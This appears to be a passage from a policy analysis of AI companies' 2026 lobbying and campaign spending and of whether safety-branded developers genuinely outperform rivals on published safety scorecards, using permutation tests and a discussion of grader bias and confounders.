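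Anthropic's lobbying isn't all about safety either. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists defence procurement and AI in health care among Anthropic's lobbying subjects, and both are markets for its products. The company's lobbying spending reached a record in the quarter when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its models, so some of the increase was probably meant to get them back on sale.

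The subjects listed in a lobbying report do not show which side a company took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. Two companies can report the same bill and lobby in opposite directions, as happened in 2025 over the plan to override state AI laws. OpenAI favoured the plan, while Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reported that Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against it. An analyst who ranked companies by total spending would treat the two companies' lobbying on that bill as the same, even though Anthropic was spending to keep state rules.

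### Two networks in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to elect candidates who prefer light regulation. Zac Moffatt, the group's co-strategist, said in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* that it backs people who understand "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI". It works through two affiliates, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Its rival, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules and has super PACs for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action.

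| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40 million, not for electing candidates |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Personal | A Public First super PAC | $1 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its founders | Investors | Leading the Future | About $100 million by June 2026 |
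| Meta | Company | Its own committees for state races | Tens of millions promised |
| Elon Musk | Personal | Campaigns in general | More than $445 million |

Musk has spent far more than anyone else, but his spending covered much more than AI. Meta set up its committees in 2025, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California, to support state candidates friendly to the industry. This is company money spent directly on elections, but federal counts of AI spending can easily leave it out because the races are in the states.

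The distinction between a company and its executives matters most for OpenAI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors combined, and names OpenAI among the donors. The accounts that itemise the money attribute it to Brockman and the investors, and none lists a gift from OpenAI itself. But the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) says that OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped to conceive Leading the Future, although both AI companies stress that they are independent of the groups. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million after a revolt by OpenAI employees.

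The revolt followed the June Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost. Think Big spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested races in the general election.

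By its own figures, Public First spent more than $63 million in all, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future. This election spending and Anthropic's lobbying contradict the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" (quoted in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

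Election wins are a limited measure of the networks' influence. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled, but many were in safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including California's Scott Wiener. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules.

### What Anthropic's $40 million could buy

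Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and the same again in July. Newspapers assumed that the first gift would pay for election advertising, and Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reported it that way. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later revealed that Anthropic had ruled this out, but said so only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on election contributions by government contractors. Anthropic may therefore have restricted the gift more to comply with the law than out of restraint. Transformer argues that the misunderstanding helped Public First by making the group look like a match for Leading the Future.

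The restriction is also looser than it sounds. A nonprofit like Public First Action can spend on elections as long as this isn't its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that elections account for less than half its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million of other donors' money on candidates. Public education can also look much like campaigning. One Public First Action advertisement said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call him.

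Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts Anthropic's share of Public First Action's $80 million at half, which seems too high. The group had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic had given only $20 million by then. The company's July gift of $20 million must have taken the total past $100 million, which makes Anthropic's share 40% at most. Few of the other donors are public.

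### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry or company shapes regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that people were exaggerating AI's dangers "so that open source models are regulated out of existence".

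Both men had interests of their own. Issue One found that Sacks and his investment firm still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies, and LeCun worked for the largest American publisher of open models. They may still be right, and the thresholds in the laws are one way to check.

Sacks's complaint about start-ups doesn't apply well to SB 53. The law's main duties cover only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under the law. SB 53 doesn't exempt open-weight models, but small developers that release them fall below the revenue threshold.

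The critics had a better case with SB 1047, because its threshold depended on training cost, not revenue, and could have reached a young company with rich investors and no sales. The bill would also have been harder on companies that publish their model weights, for the reasons Meta gave at the time. But Anthropic asked for amendments that made the bill less demanding for every developer. A company trying to shut out newcomers would have had little reason to do that, though one trying to reduce its own costs would have had good reason.

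The charge is more plausible when it concerns big competitors. Suppose a law's paperwork, incident reporting and audits cost $5 million a year. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue would pay 1% of its revenue, and one with $50 billion would pay 0.01%. A developer that already does most of the work would pay less still, so a disclosure law costs Anthropic little and costs xAI more. But xAI would be paying to do what its competitors already do, and legislators often write the better companies' practices into law to make the others follow them.

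The charge of self-interest is strongest for measures that get less attention in this debate. Anthropic also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against the copying of models by distillation (Anthropic, 2026). These would hurt DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which compete with Anthropic partly by giving their models away, and would cost Anthropic almost nothing. Its stated reason is national security, and many people with no stake in the company agree with it. But these measures also serve Anthropic's commercial interest, so we can't tell from its lobbying which motive drives it.

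### Anthropic's reply

When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action, it denied that the policies it was supporting were for its own benefit, arguing that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It said transparency rules should apply only to the developers of the most powerful models and it wasn't trying to hold back smaller developers. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, supports this.

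Anthropic's July proposals go further, asking that governments verify companies' safety claims, fine them, and be able to slow or block a dangerous model. The timing makes this more persuasive, since the Commerce Department had suspended Anthropic's own Fable 5 a month earlier. But a company in that position might simply prefer a law with clear procedures to sudden orders. The proposals could also be a problem for open models, because Anthropic wants frontier developers to maintain "a robust security program", and a company can hardly protect weights that it publishes. Unless legislators drafted that duty carefully, LeCun's complaint would be much harder to dismiss.

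### What would separate self-interest from conviction

Self-interest and concern for safety would lead a company to act the same way most of the time. A reputation for safety helps sell models to banks and hospitals, so supporting regulation could be profitable even when complying with the rules costs money. To tell the two motives apart, we need cases where they would lead a company to act differently.

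The 2025 fight over state laws is the best test so far of whether a company's support for regulation is self-serving. A federal override would have freed Anthropic and other developers from state rules. Albergotti reports that Anthropic's lobbying against the override angered White House officials while most technology companies were seeking their favor. Together with the Pentagon contract it refused, this suggests that Anthropic will give up something for its policy views, though it is evidence about only one company.

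OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. It endorsed audits in Illinois, while its president paid for a campaign against the legislator who wrote New York's law. Google's record is simple. Its trade bodies have opposed rules that would cost it money, as most companies' trade bodies do. Neither record suggests that the company is trying to burden its rivals through regulation. The people who finance Leading the Future also have a stake in the outcome, because they invest in companies that lighter rules would favour. An analyst who discounts Anthropic's views for self-interest therefore has to discount theirs as well.

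Better evidence may come from internal documents, if the Federal Trade Commission's investigation or a lawsuit makes any public. It could also come from Anthropic's response if legislators proposed a rule that would restrict it more than its competitors, such as strict limits on how developers use unreleased models in their own research. METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic gains a great deal from using models this way. If Anthropic supported such a rule, its support would be hard to explain as an attack on rivals.

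## What nine companies and a panel of graders can show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank highest on most published ratings. A sceptic can object that nine companies are too few to prove anything, and that a handful of people chose the grades. The July 2026 Safety Index is the best place to examine both objections, because it gives all nine companies an overall score.

Under the standard grouping, the three safety-branded developers average 2.32, a C+, and the other six average 0.75, a D-. The gap is 1.56 grade points. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still average about 1.4 points more than the other six.

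### Relabelling the companies

A permutation test assumes that a safety mission has nothing to do with a company's score, so any three companies could have had the safety-branded label. The p-value is the share of all possible labellings that give a gap at least as large as the real one. There are 84 ways to pick three companies out of nine, and only the real labelling picks the top three, so p is 1/84, or 0.012.

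For the other groupings, we have to choose how to measure the gap. The rank sum adds up the places the group's members hold, so a low total is good. The difference in means uses the scores themselves. Under the wide grouping, which adds xAI, the group holds first, second, third and seventh place, a rank sum of 13. Seven of the 126 ways to pick four companies do at least as well, so p is 0.056. By difference in means, only four of the 126 do at least as well, so p is 0.032.

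The rank sum and the average score disagree because the top three companies are far ahead on points. A group in first, second, fourth and sixth place also has a rank sum of 13, but no group that leaves out one of the top three can match the real group's average. An analyst could therefore make the wide grouping pass or fail the common 0.05 cut-off by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

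| Scores and companies | Grouping | Possible labellings | Lowest possible p | p by rank sum | p by difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Index, all nine | Standard | 84 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Safety Index, all nine | Wide | 126 | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| Safety Index, all nine | Narrow | 9 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Safety Index, five US companies | Standard | 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
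| SaferAI, all twelve | Standard | 220 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| SaferAI, five US companies | Standard | 10 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

For Anthropic alone, p cannot fall below 1/9, even with a perfect score. Among the five US companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), it cannot fall below 1/10. A result of 0.1 there is the best the safety-branded group could have achieved, so the test is too weak to show whether the mission makes a difference.

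The SaferAI scores, from Stelling and colleagues, are a partial check because they rate twelve companies on their safety frameworks alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank first, second and fifth. Of the 220 ways to label three of the twelve companies as safety-branded, four do as well or better. The result is much weaker among the five US companies, where Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind raises p from 0.1 to 0.2.

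These p-values count only gaps in favour of the safety-branded group. A reader who suspects that a safety mission could equally be a cover for worse conduct would also count the labelling that marks the bottom three companies as safety-branded. Using rank sums, this doubles the first p-value to 0.024.

### Why the choice of competitors matters

The p-value also depends on which other companies are in the comparison. If the Institute had graded three more weak developers, the same top three would have given a p of 1/220, or 0.005, with no new evidence about Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Leaving DeepSeek and Mistral out of the original nine would raise p to 1/35, or 0.029.

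The Future of Life Institute picks companies mainly from a public ranking of models, but also wants at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for this edition even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection.

The Transparency Index by Wan and colleagues covers eight of the nine companies. Among those eight, the three safety-branded companies have the highest average topic scores, which gives a p of 1/56, or 0.018. But the index also scored five other companies, and IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all beat Anthropic. With all thirteen companies in the test, about a quarter of the ways of labelling three companies as safety-branded do as well as the real one. OpenAI's place in the top three of the eight also depends on a one-point lead over Meta, which counts the same in a rank test as a thirty-point lead.

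### When the companies are the whole population

Statistical tests usually help people generalise from a sample, such as a thousand voters, to a population. The nine companies are nearly the whole population of frontier developers, so the difference between their July 2026 scores is a fact that needs no test.

A permutation test supports firmer conclusions in an experiment, where the researcher assigns the labels at random. Here, founders chose whether to adopt a safety mission, and they also chose whom to hire, where to locate and what to sell. A p of 0.012 therefore means only that the real labelling is unusual among the 84. It does not mean there is a 98.8% chance the mission caused the gap, and it does not rule out other causes, such as company size.

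Zhu faced the same difficulty when comparing versions of safety frameworks, because the study includes every published version Zhu could trace. Zhu follows the statisticians Berk, Western and Weiss, who treat such a complete set as one outcome of a process that could have turned out differently. Under this approach, the p-value for the companies would describe an imagined rerun of the AI industry's history in which missions and safety practices were unrelated. This is a reasonable way to think about chance, but the reader has to accept that such a rerun makes sense.

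The p-value also assumes the companies are independent, which they are not. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and took their ideas about safety with them. Other developers copied Anthropic's framework, and Sam Altman matched Dario Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators. If OpenAI and Anthropic count as one unit because of their shared origin, there are eight units and p rises to 1/28, or 0.036. If all three safety-branded developers count as one community with shared staff and habits, there are seven units and p cannot fall below 1/7, or 0.14. Nobody can say exactly how many independent companies there are, so p is only a rough guide.

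Breaking the scores into smaller pieces doesn't add independent observations. Stelling and colleagues published 780 scores, one for each of twelve companies on each of 65 criteria. Treating them as 780 independent observations could produce a tiny p-value, but the sample would still be only twelve companies with one document each. Zhu avoided this mistake when testing whether developers disclose more of their changes in an itemised changelog than in a narrative announcement. The study had 392 changes but only eight pairs of versions, so Zhu permuted the labels of the eight pairs. Disclosure was eight percentage points higher in itemised changelogs, but p was 0.13.

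### Three editions of the Safety Index

If the gap were an accident of one round of grading, it should appear in some editions and not others. Readers can check this by comparing the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) with the December 2025 edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
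| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |
| Mean of the safety-branded three | 2.17 | 2.35 | 2.32 |
| Mean of Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek | – | 1.08 | 0.84 |

The same three companies led every edition, in the same order. This supports the ranking, but the three editions are not independent confirmations of it, because they graded mostly the same companies on mostly the same indicators, with many of the same graders.

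Among the eight companies graded in both editions, the gap between the leaders and the others grew from about 1.3 points in December 2025 to about 1.5 in July 2026. The leaders' average barely moved, while the others' fell, mostly because xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point. Without those two, the others' average fell only from 1.07 to 1.02.

DeepSeek's scores show how much the grades can move. They went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 in a year, and it is hard to think of anything the company did that would explain both changes. Z.ai's scores rose and fell in a similar way, though less sharply. The scores rose in the edition in which the Institute first gave graders a guide to Chinese regulation and two new graders joined. They fell in the next edition, although graders still had the guide. DeepSeek's swings are nearly as large as the 0.69 points that separate Google DeepMind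 from Meta in July 2026, the margin on which the p-value of 0.012 depends. These swings may overstate the uncertainty for the leaders, whose scores moved much less and who give graders more evidence.

The panel also changed between the last two editions. The Future of Life Institute had eight graders in December 2025 and seven in July 2026, after Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left and Robert Trager joined. Six people graded both editions. The two current harms indicators on incidents and military use were also new in July 2026.

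Those two indicators can explain little of the widening gap. If we convert the letter grades to points, the five lower companies averaged about the same in current harms in both editions. xAI already had an F in that area in December, so most of its fall must have come from other areas. The five companies lost about two-thirds of a point each in risk assessment and in governance, and about half a point in information sharing. The leaders also lost almost half a point in risk assessment, which suggests that the panel graded that area more strictly or that companies' testing had generally got worse.

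The Institute could settle much of this by comparing the grades that the six returning members gave in each edition. If those six also lowered their grades for xAI and DeepSeek, the change in the panel's membership would be a poor explanation for the drop. Outsiders can't do this because individual grades are confidential.

### Seven people's judgement

Because the graders set their own weights and mark only some of the domains, one grader could strongly influence a score. In December 2025 the Institute required at least three graders for each domain score. It doesn't state a minimum for July 2026, or how many people graded each domain.

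One biased grader could not easily have produced the top three. Suppose that three people graded each domain, and that one of them always graded Google DeepMind a full letter too high and Meta a full letter too low. Correcting those grades would lower Google DeepMind's overall score by a third of a point to 1.68 and raise Meta's by the same amount to 1.65, leaving Google DeepMind just ahead.

A bias that all the graders shared is a bigger threat. If each of them marked Google DeepMind about a third of a letter grade too high and Meta the same amount too low, the two companies would really be level. One likely source of such a bias is the halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone raises the marks they get on unrelated questions. The graders knew which company they were marking, and anyone who works on AI safety would already have an opinion of Anthropic and of xAI. The safety-branded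 three lead in all six domains, but those leads aren't six independent pieces of evidence if a grader's general view of a company affected several of the marks.

There is also evidence that the graders did not simply favour the safety-branded companies. The panel gave none of the top-ranked companies more than a D+ for existential safety. It put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic for risk assessment and gave Alibaba credit for stronger benchmark results than the graders had expected. Two of the graders publicly criticise the whole industry. Stuart Russell complained that companies have abandoned earlier commitments, and David Krueger called their lack of credible safety plans "scandalous", according to the Future of Life Institute's website. These graders do not sound like uncritical admirers, but someone who thinks every company is failing may still rank the safety-branded ones too high.

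The average grade, which is all readers see, also hides disagreement among reviewers. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers thought there was little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Both views are defensible, but they lead to different grades for the same missing evidence.

### Criteria that suit safety-minded companies

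A more basic problem, which the Institute acknowledges, is that it can't always distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice and may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a company's safety culture. A company that publishes frameworks, specifications and safety research will do well on indicators based on them. A competitor might be equally careful without writing any of this down, although a company that takes extreme risks seriously would probably have some documentation to show.

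Existential safety makes up a sixth of the overall score, and the Institute says that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. A reader who cares mainly about harm to today's users might leave the domain out. That would widen the gap, because all the companies do badly there and the other six have an F, the lowest possible grade.

The SaferAI criteria come from other industries, which helps to answer the complaint that the evaluators built their tests around what safety-minded companies already do. Anthropic and OpenAI still came first and second. Google DeepMind did not do as well, so its position depends more on the choice of criteria than theirs do.

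Two of the Institute's ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed the Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. An evaluator should not score companies on cooperation with its own campaign, but the effect on the results is small. If graders weighted the ten indicators equally, these two could add at most about 0.14 points to a company's overall score.

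### The survey and the top five

The survey may matter more through the evidence it gives graders. The five companies that answered it in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, were also the top five scorers. The same was true of the five that answered for the December 2025 edition. Between the two editions, Meta began answering and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, while xAI stopped answering and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

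This pattern has at least three possible explanations. A company gains by answering, because its answers give graders information about whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use that they couldn't find elsewhere. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to answer. A company that takes safety seriously may also have someone whose job includes dealing with the Institute. Meta's rise fits any of these, since it had also published a fuller framework and run more tests.

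The five companies that answered in 2026 were also the top five scorers, but this match depends on a difference of 0.01. Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba didn't answer and scored 0.87, so the match would be gone if one grader had scored Alibaba slightly higher. Still, the gap between companies that answered and those that didn't makes it harder to attribute higher scores to the safety mission, because all three safety-branded developers answered both times. If the test compares them only with the other two that answered in 2026, Meta and Z.ai, there are ten possible labellings and p is again 0.1.

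Wan and colleagues found a similar effect in the Transparency Index, where companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to collect. The difference probably reflects effort as well as openness.

### Evaluators' ties

People who know enough to rate frontier developers often have connections with them. SaferAI, for example, helped with G42's framework. Removing G42, which came third, from the SaferAI comparison moves Google DeepMind up a place, which lowers the p-value for the standard grouping from 0.018 to 0.012. So if the connection did make SaferAI generous to G42, that generosity made the safety-branded group look slightly worse.

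The Transparency Index has a closer tie to one of the nine companies. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclosed this and said that they had finished the scores before he moved, that he did no further work on the project, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. These precautions are sensible, though a researcher may be considering a job before he accepts it. Google finished in the middle of the index, so there is no obvious sign that it benefited.

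The Institute says it chose graders without conflicts of interest. Krueger was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and companies score higher on the index for allowing such tests. This tie is weak, and experts with no ties would be hard to find. It would be more useful to require evaluators to list every tie, as SaferAI and Wan and colleagues did, and to show whether the ranking changes without the affected scores.

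### How to run a fairer comparison

Before the next edition of the index, an analyst should choose the safety-branded group, the companies to compare it with, the criteria and the measure of the gap, and publish these decisions with a date. Those decisions may still need revising. Zhu fixed the coding rules in advance but had to revise them after the first round raised six questions they didn't answer. An analyst who has to revise the rules should publish both versions and report the results under each, as Zhu did for the main figures.

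Graders should also mark evidence without knowing which company it comes from. An assistant could remove company and model names and rewrite distinctive phrases, such as "Responsible Scaling Policy". Experts would still recognise some of the documents, so the organisers should ask them to guess the company after each grade. If Anthropic gets higher marks when graders recognise it than when they mistake it for another company, its reputation is raising its marks. Zhu had fresh copies of a Claude model recode 249 disputed passages without seeing the earlier codes, and changed 37 codes as a result, which shows that blind checks can find mistakes even when the person running them also designed the rules.

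The Institute could publish each grader's marks under a number instead of a name, which would protect confidentiality and let outsiders measure agreement. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Zhu reports an alpha of 0.92 between the final codes and those of two other models on whether companies had weakened or strengthened a commitment, but only about 0.6 on whether they had announced the change. The usual minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667, so the study's result on weakening is more reliable than its result on disclosure. Neither the Institute nor SaferAI has published a comparable figure. Stelling and colleagues had other researchers review every score and discussed the differences until few remained, which improves the scores but hides how much the researchers disagreed at first.

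The panel could grade the companies on public evidence first, then grade them again after reading their survey answers. The difference would show how much a company gains from answering, and whether xAI fell because of its conduct or because it didn't answer.

The effect of the weights is easier to check because anyone can vary them. Converted to points, the letter grades give the safety-branded group a lead of about 1.2 points in existential safety, 1.4 in current harms, 1.7 in safety frameworks, 1.9 in governance, and just under 2.0 in both information sharing and risk assessment. Any weighting of the six domains therefore gives a lead between about 1.2 and 2.0 points.

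Scorecards would mislead readers less if they reported ranges. The 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is meaningless. The Institute could recalculate every score leaving out one grader at a time and publish the highest and lowest results. Outsiders can run a similar check by leaving out companies. When Zhu dropped each developer in turn, the share of changes that weakened a commitment stayed between 67% and 78%, so no single company was responsible for the result.

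The best way to make grading less subjective is to count facts wherever possible. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives a score and a reason for each item, such as a point for naming the company's web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. A reader who disagrees can look up the source and change the score. Delays in publishing system cards, the number of outside testers and a company's position on a bill can be checked the same way.

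Counting can also make the safety-branded group look less impressive. METR records whether each company's safety policy contains certain elements, without judging how good they are. Five of these elements are conditions for halting development, efforts to draw out a model's full abilities, how often the company tests, who is accountable, and how the policy may change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all five, but so do Meta, Microsoft and G42. xAI has two, and the four companies without a policy have none.

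A permutation test on those counts gives a p of 0.048 for all nine companies, but 0.4 for the five American ones, because Meta ties with the leaders. Meta's policy gets the same count as Anthropic's, although the Institute's graders thought Anthropic's was clearly better. The graders may be right, since a company can mention an element in a vague sentence and get the same mark as one that explains it in detail. Both methods put companies with a framework far ahead of companies without one, but only the graders' judgement puts the three safety-branded companies ahead of Meta.

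## Is it the mission or something else

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ from the other six companies in more than their missions. All three have American owners and a great deal of money, build some of the most capable models, and keep the weights of their best models private. Any of these traits could lead a company to test and publish more. Each may therefore be a confounder, a trait associated with both the mission and the better practice, whose effect an analyst can mistake for the mission's.

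No two frontier developers differ only in their missions. An analyst can still look for companies that share a trait with the leading three but have no safety mission, or follow one company as a trait changes and its mission stays the same.

### Size and public exposure

A large company may publish safety documents whatever its founders believed, because it has lawyers, policy staff and a reputation to protect. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are a fair test of this explanation, since they are three of the biggest companies that signed the White House commitments and have no safety mission. In the scores from Wang and colleagues, they average 69%, compared with 80% for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

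The three safety-branded signatories average 33 points more than the thirteen without a safety mission, which average about 47%. They lead Microsoft, Amazon and Meta by only 11 points, or a little over three of the 30 indicators. Comparing them only with the biggest AI developers therefore removes two-thirds of their lead.

Company size alone probably doesn't explain the scores. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last with 13.3%, while Anthropic, one of the six high scorers, was less than four years old when the evidence period ended. All six compete at the frontier and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has published technical reports partly to help companies meet such commitments.

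Comparing companies within the Forum may understate the effect of their missions, though. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI founded it with Microsoft in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. If the founders' missions led them to create the Forum, and the Forum then improved practice at Amazon and Meta, the 11-point gap doesn't count that improvement.

Company size makes no visible difference to disclosure. Wan and colleagues divided the companies they scored into six established firms and seven start-ups. Based on the paper's final scores, the established firms average 41 points and the start-ups 40, though some of the group averages reported in the paper do not match those scores.

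Public exposure does not explain the gap either. Meta has billions of users and years of hostile press, yet it has a D- for current harms, while Anthropic, with far fewer consumers, has the best grade. Exposure may well make a company careful about what it publishes, but the most exposed companies do not have the top grades.

### Capability

A model that cannot help with a cyberattack needs less testing than one that can. Companies with weaker models might therefore be right to test less, and the leading three might test more simply because their models are more capable.

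The best check is to compare companies whose models have similar abilities. In the evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected, xAI reported that Grok 4.1 performed much like other frontier models on tests of biological knowledge and cyberattack skills. Yet xAI tested it far less thoroughly than OpenAI tested GPT-5.5. Meta, which has no safety mission either, tested Muse Spark widely. Capability may explain why Meta now tests so much, but xAI's limited testing needs another explanation.

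Another approach is to match models by ability instead of date. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, after more than 50 outside experts had probed the model. Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, is more capable than GPT-4, and the Institute found no report that Mistral had tested it for dangerous abilities.

Mistral could reply that GPT-4's capabilities were new at the time, and that nearly three years of public use had since shown models of that strength to be fairly harmless. That is a reasonable argument for lighter testing, but a weaker one for no testing at all, because Mistral published the model's weights.

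A safety mission may also affect behavior partly through capability. Anthropic argues that it has to build frontier models to do useful safety research, so controlling for capability could again remove part of the mission's effect.

### Open weights

Several scorecard indicators reward things only a company running its own model can do, such as watching for misuse or paying people who find jailbreaks in the live service. Mistral and the Chinese developers could lose marks on these however careful they are.

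Companies that publish their flagship models' weights score higher on disclosure, on average. In the Transparency Index, the five that do so average 50 points and the other eight average 35. IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole lead, since the other three open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, average only 30. But those three still did better than xAI and Mistral, the only closed developers among the nine companies with no current safety mission, which scored 14 and 18. Wan and colleagues count Mistral as closed because they scored its Medium 3 model.

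Publishing weights also does not prevent a company from testing its models rigorously. To test gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible before publishing the weights. A developer that publishes weights without such testing has chosen to skip it.

### Customers

A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know how the developer trained and tested the model. A person chatting on a phone can do much less with that information. Developers that sell to businesses therefore have a commercial reason to disclose more.

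In the Transparency Index, business-focused companies score higher on average than companies that also serve consumers. Wan and colleagues call a company business-focused if it sells access to its model through its own API, which lets other firms' software use the model, and has no consumer app on the Google Play Store. The four such companies, IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, average 68 points, while the seven that have both an API and a consumer app average 30. On the ten indicators about risks and how companies reduce them, the business-focused four average 6.0, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google average 5.7. Selling to businesses is therefore associated with at least as much disclosure about risk as a safety mission is, although the four companies' models are mostly less capable, which makes openness easier.

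This cannot explain the gap among the companies compared here, because nearly all of them sell to both kinds of customer. Among those that do, the three safety-branded companies average 41 points, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI average 23. But the categories are crude. Anthropic depends much more on business customers than OpenAI does, which might account for some of its 11-point lead. Comparing each company's score with the share of its revenue from businesses would test this.

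Amazon and IBM both sell to businesses, but their scores are 56 points apart. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Stanford HAI's summary of the index, concludes from differences like this that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. This suggests that the cause is something inside the company, though not necessarily a safety mission, since IBM scored higher and has none.

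### What Chinese developers tell the state

A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public has to register its algorithm, carry out a security assessment, keep records of where its training data came from and make its model refuse certain requests. According to the Future of Life Institute, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, suspend the service or remove it from app stores.

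A national standard sets out how to do the security assessment. It is formally voluntary, but companies follow it because regulators refer to it when judging compliance with the binding rules. The internet regulator publishes lists of registered services and algorithms, but not the assessments.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai may therefore have done work that evaluators who read only public documents cannot credit. The Chinese state also tells them what it expects, sometimes years ahead, through drafts and policy documents. Wan and colleagues gave Alibaba and DeepSeek the same mark on 88 of 100 indicators, which suggests their shared setting influences what they publish.

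The filings probably contain little about the dangers that count most in Western scorecards, though, because the binding national rules do not cover them. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 does call for attention to loss of control and to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. The Institute's graders described leaving the subject to the government as "complete passivity" about existential safety. An evaluator with confidential access to the filings could determine how much the public record leaves out.

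Country explains only a small part of the gap. In the July 2026 index, the three safety-branded companies lead the other six by 1.56 grade points, and they lead the other two American companies, Meta and xAI, by 1.33. Mistral has the lowest score, although it is based in the European Union, where the law on AI is strictest. Nobody can test whether a safety mission would make a difference under Chinese rules, because no leading Chinese developer has one.

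### Legal duties

The three safety-branded developers published their frameworks before any law required them to, so legal duty cannot explain why they were early. It may explain much of what has happened since, because the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and SB 53 in January 2026. If companies now publish because they have to, the gap between safety-branded and other developers should narrow in the documents the law requires and persist in everything else.

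Meta is the most promising case. Its overall score rose by 0.22 points between December 2025 and July 2026. Three months after SB 53 took effect, Meta published the fuller framework that helped raise its score. The Institute links the fuller frameworks from Meta and four other companies to approaching American and European deadlines.

Other things changed at Meta in the same months. It answered the Institute's survey, and the Institute's graders noticed a different attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. xAI had the same legal duties as Meta, but its score fell by more than half a point.

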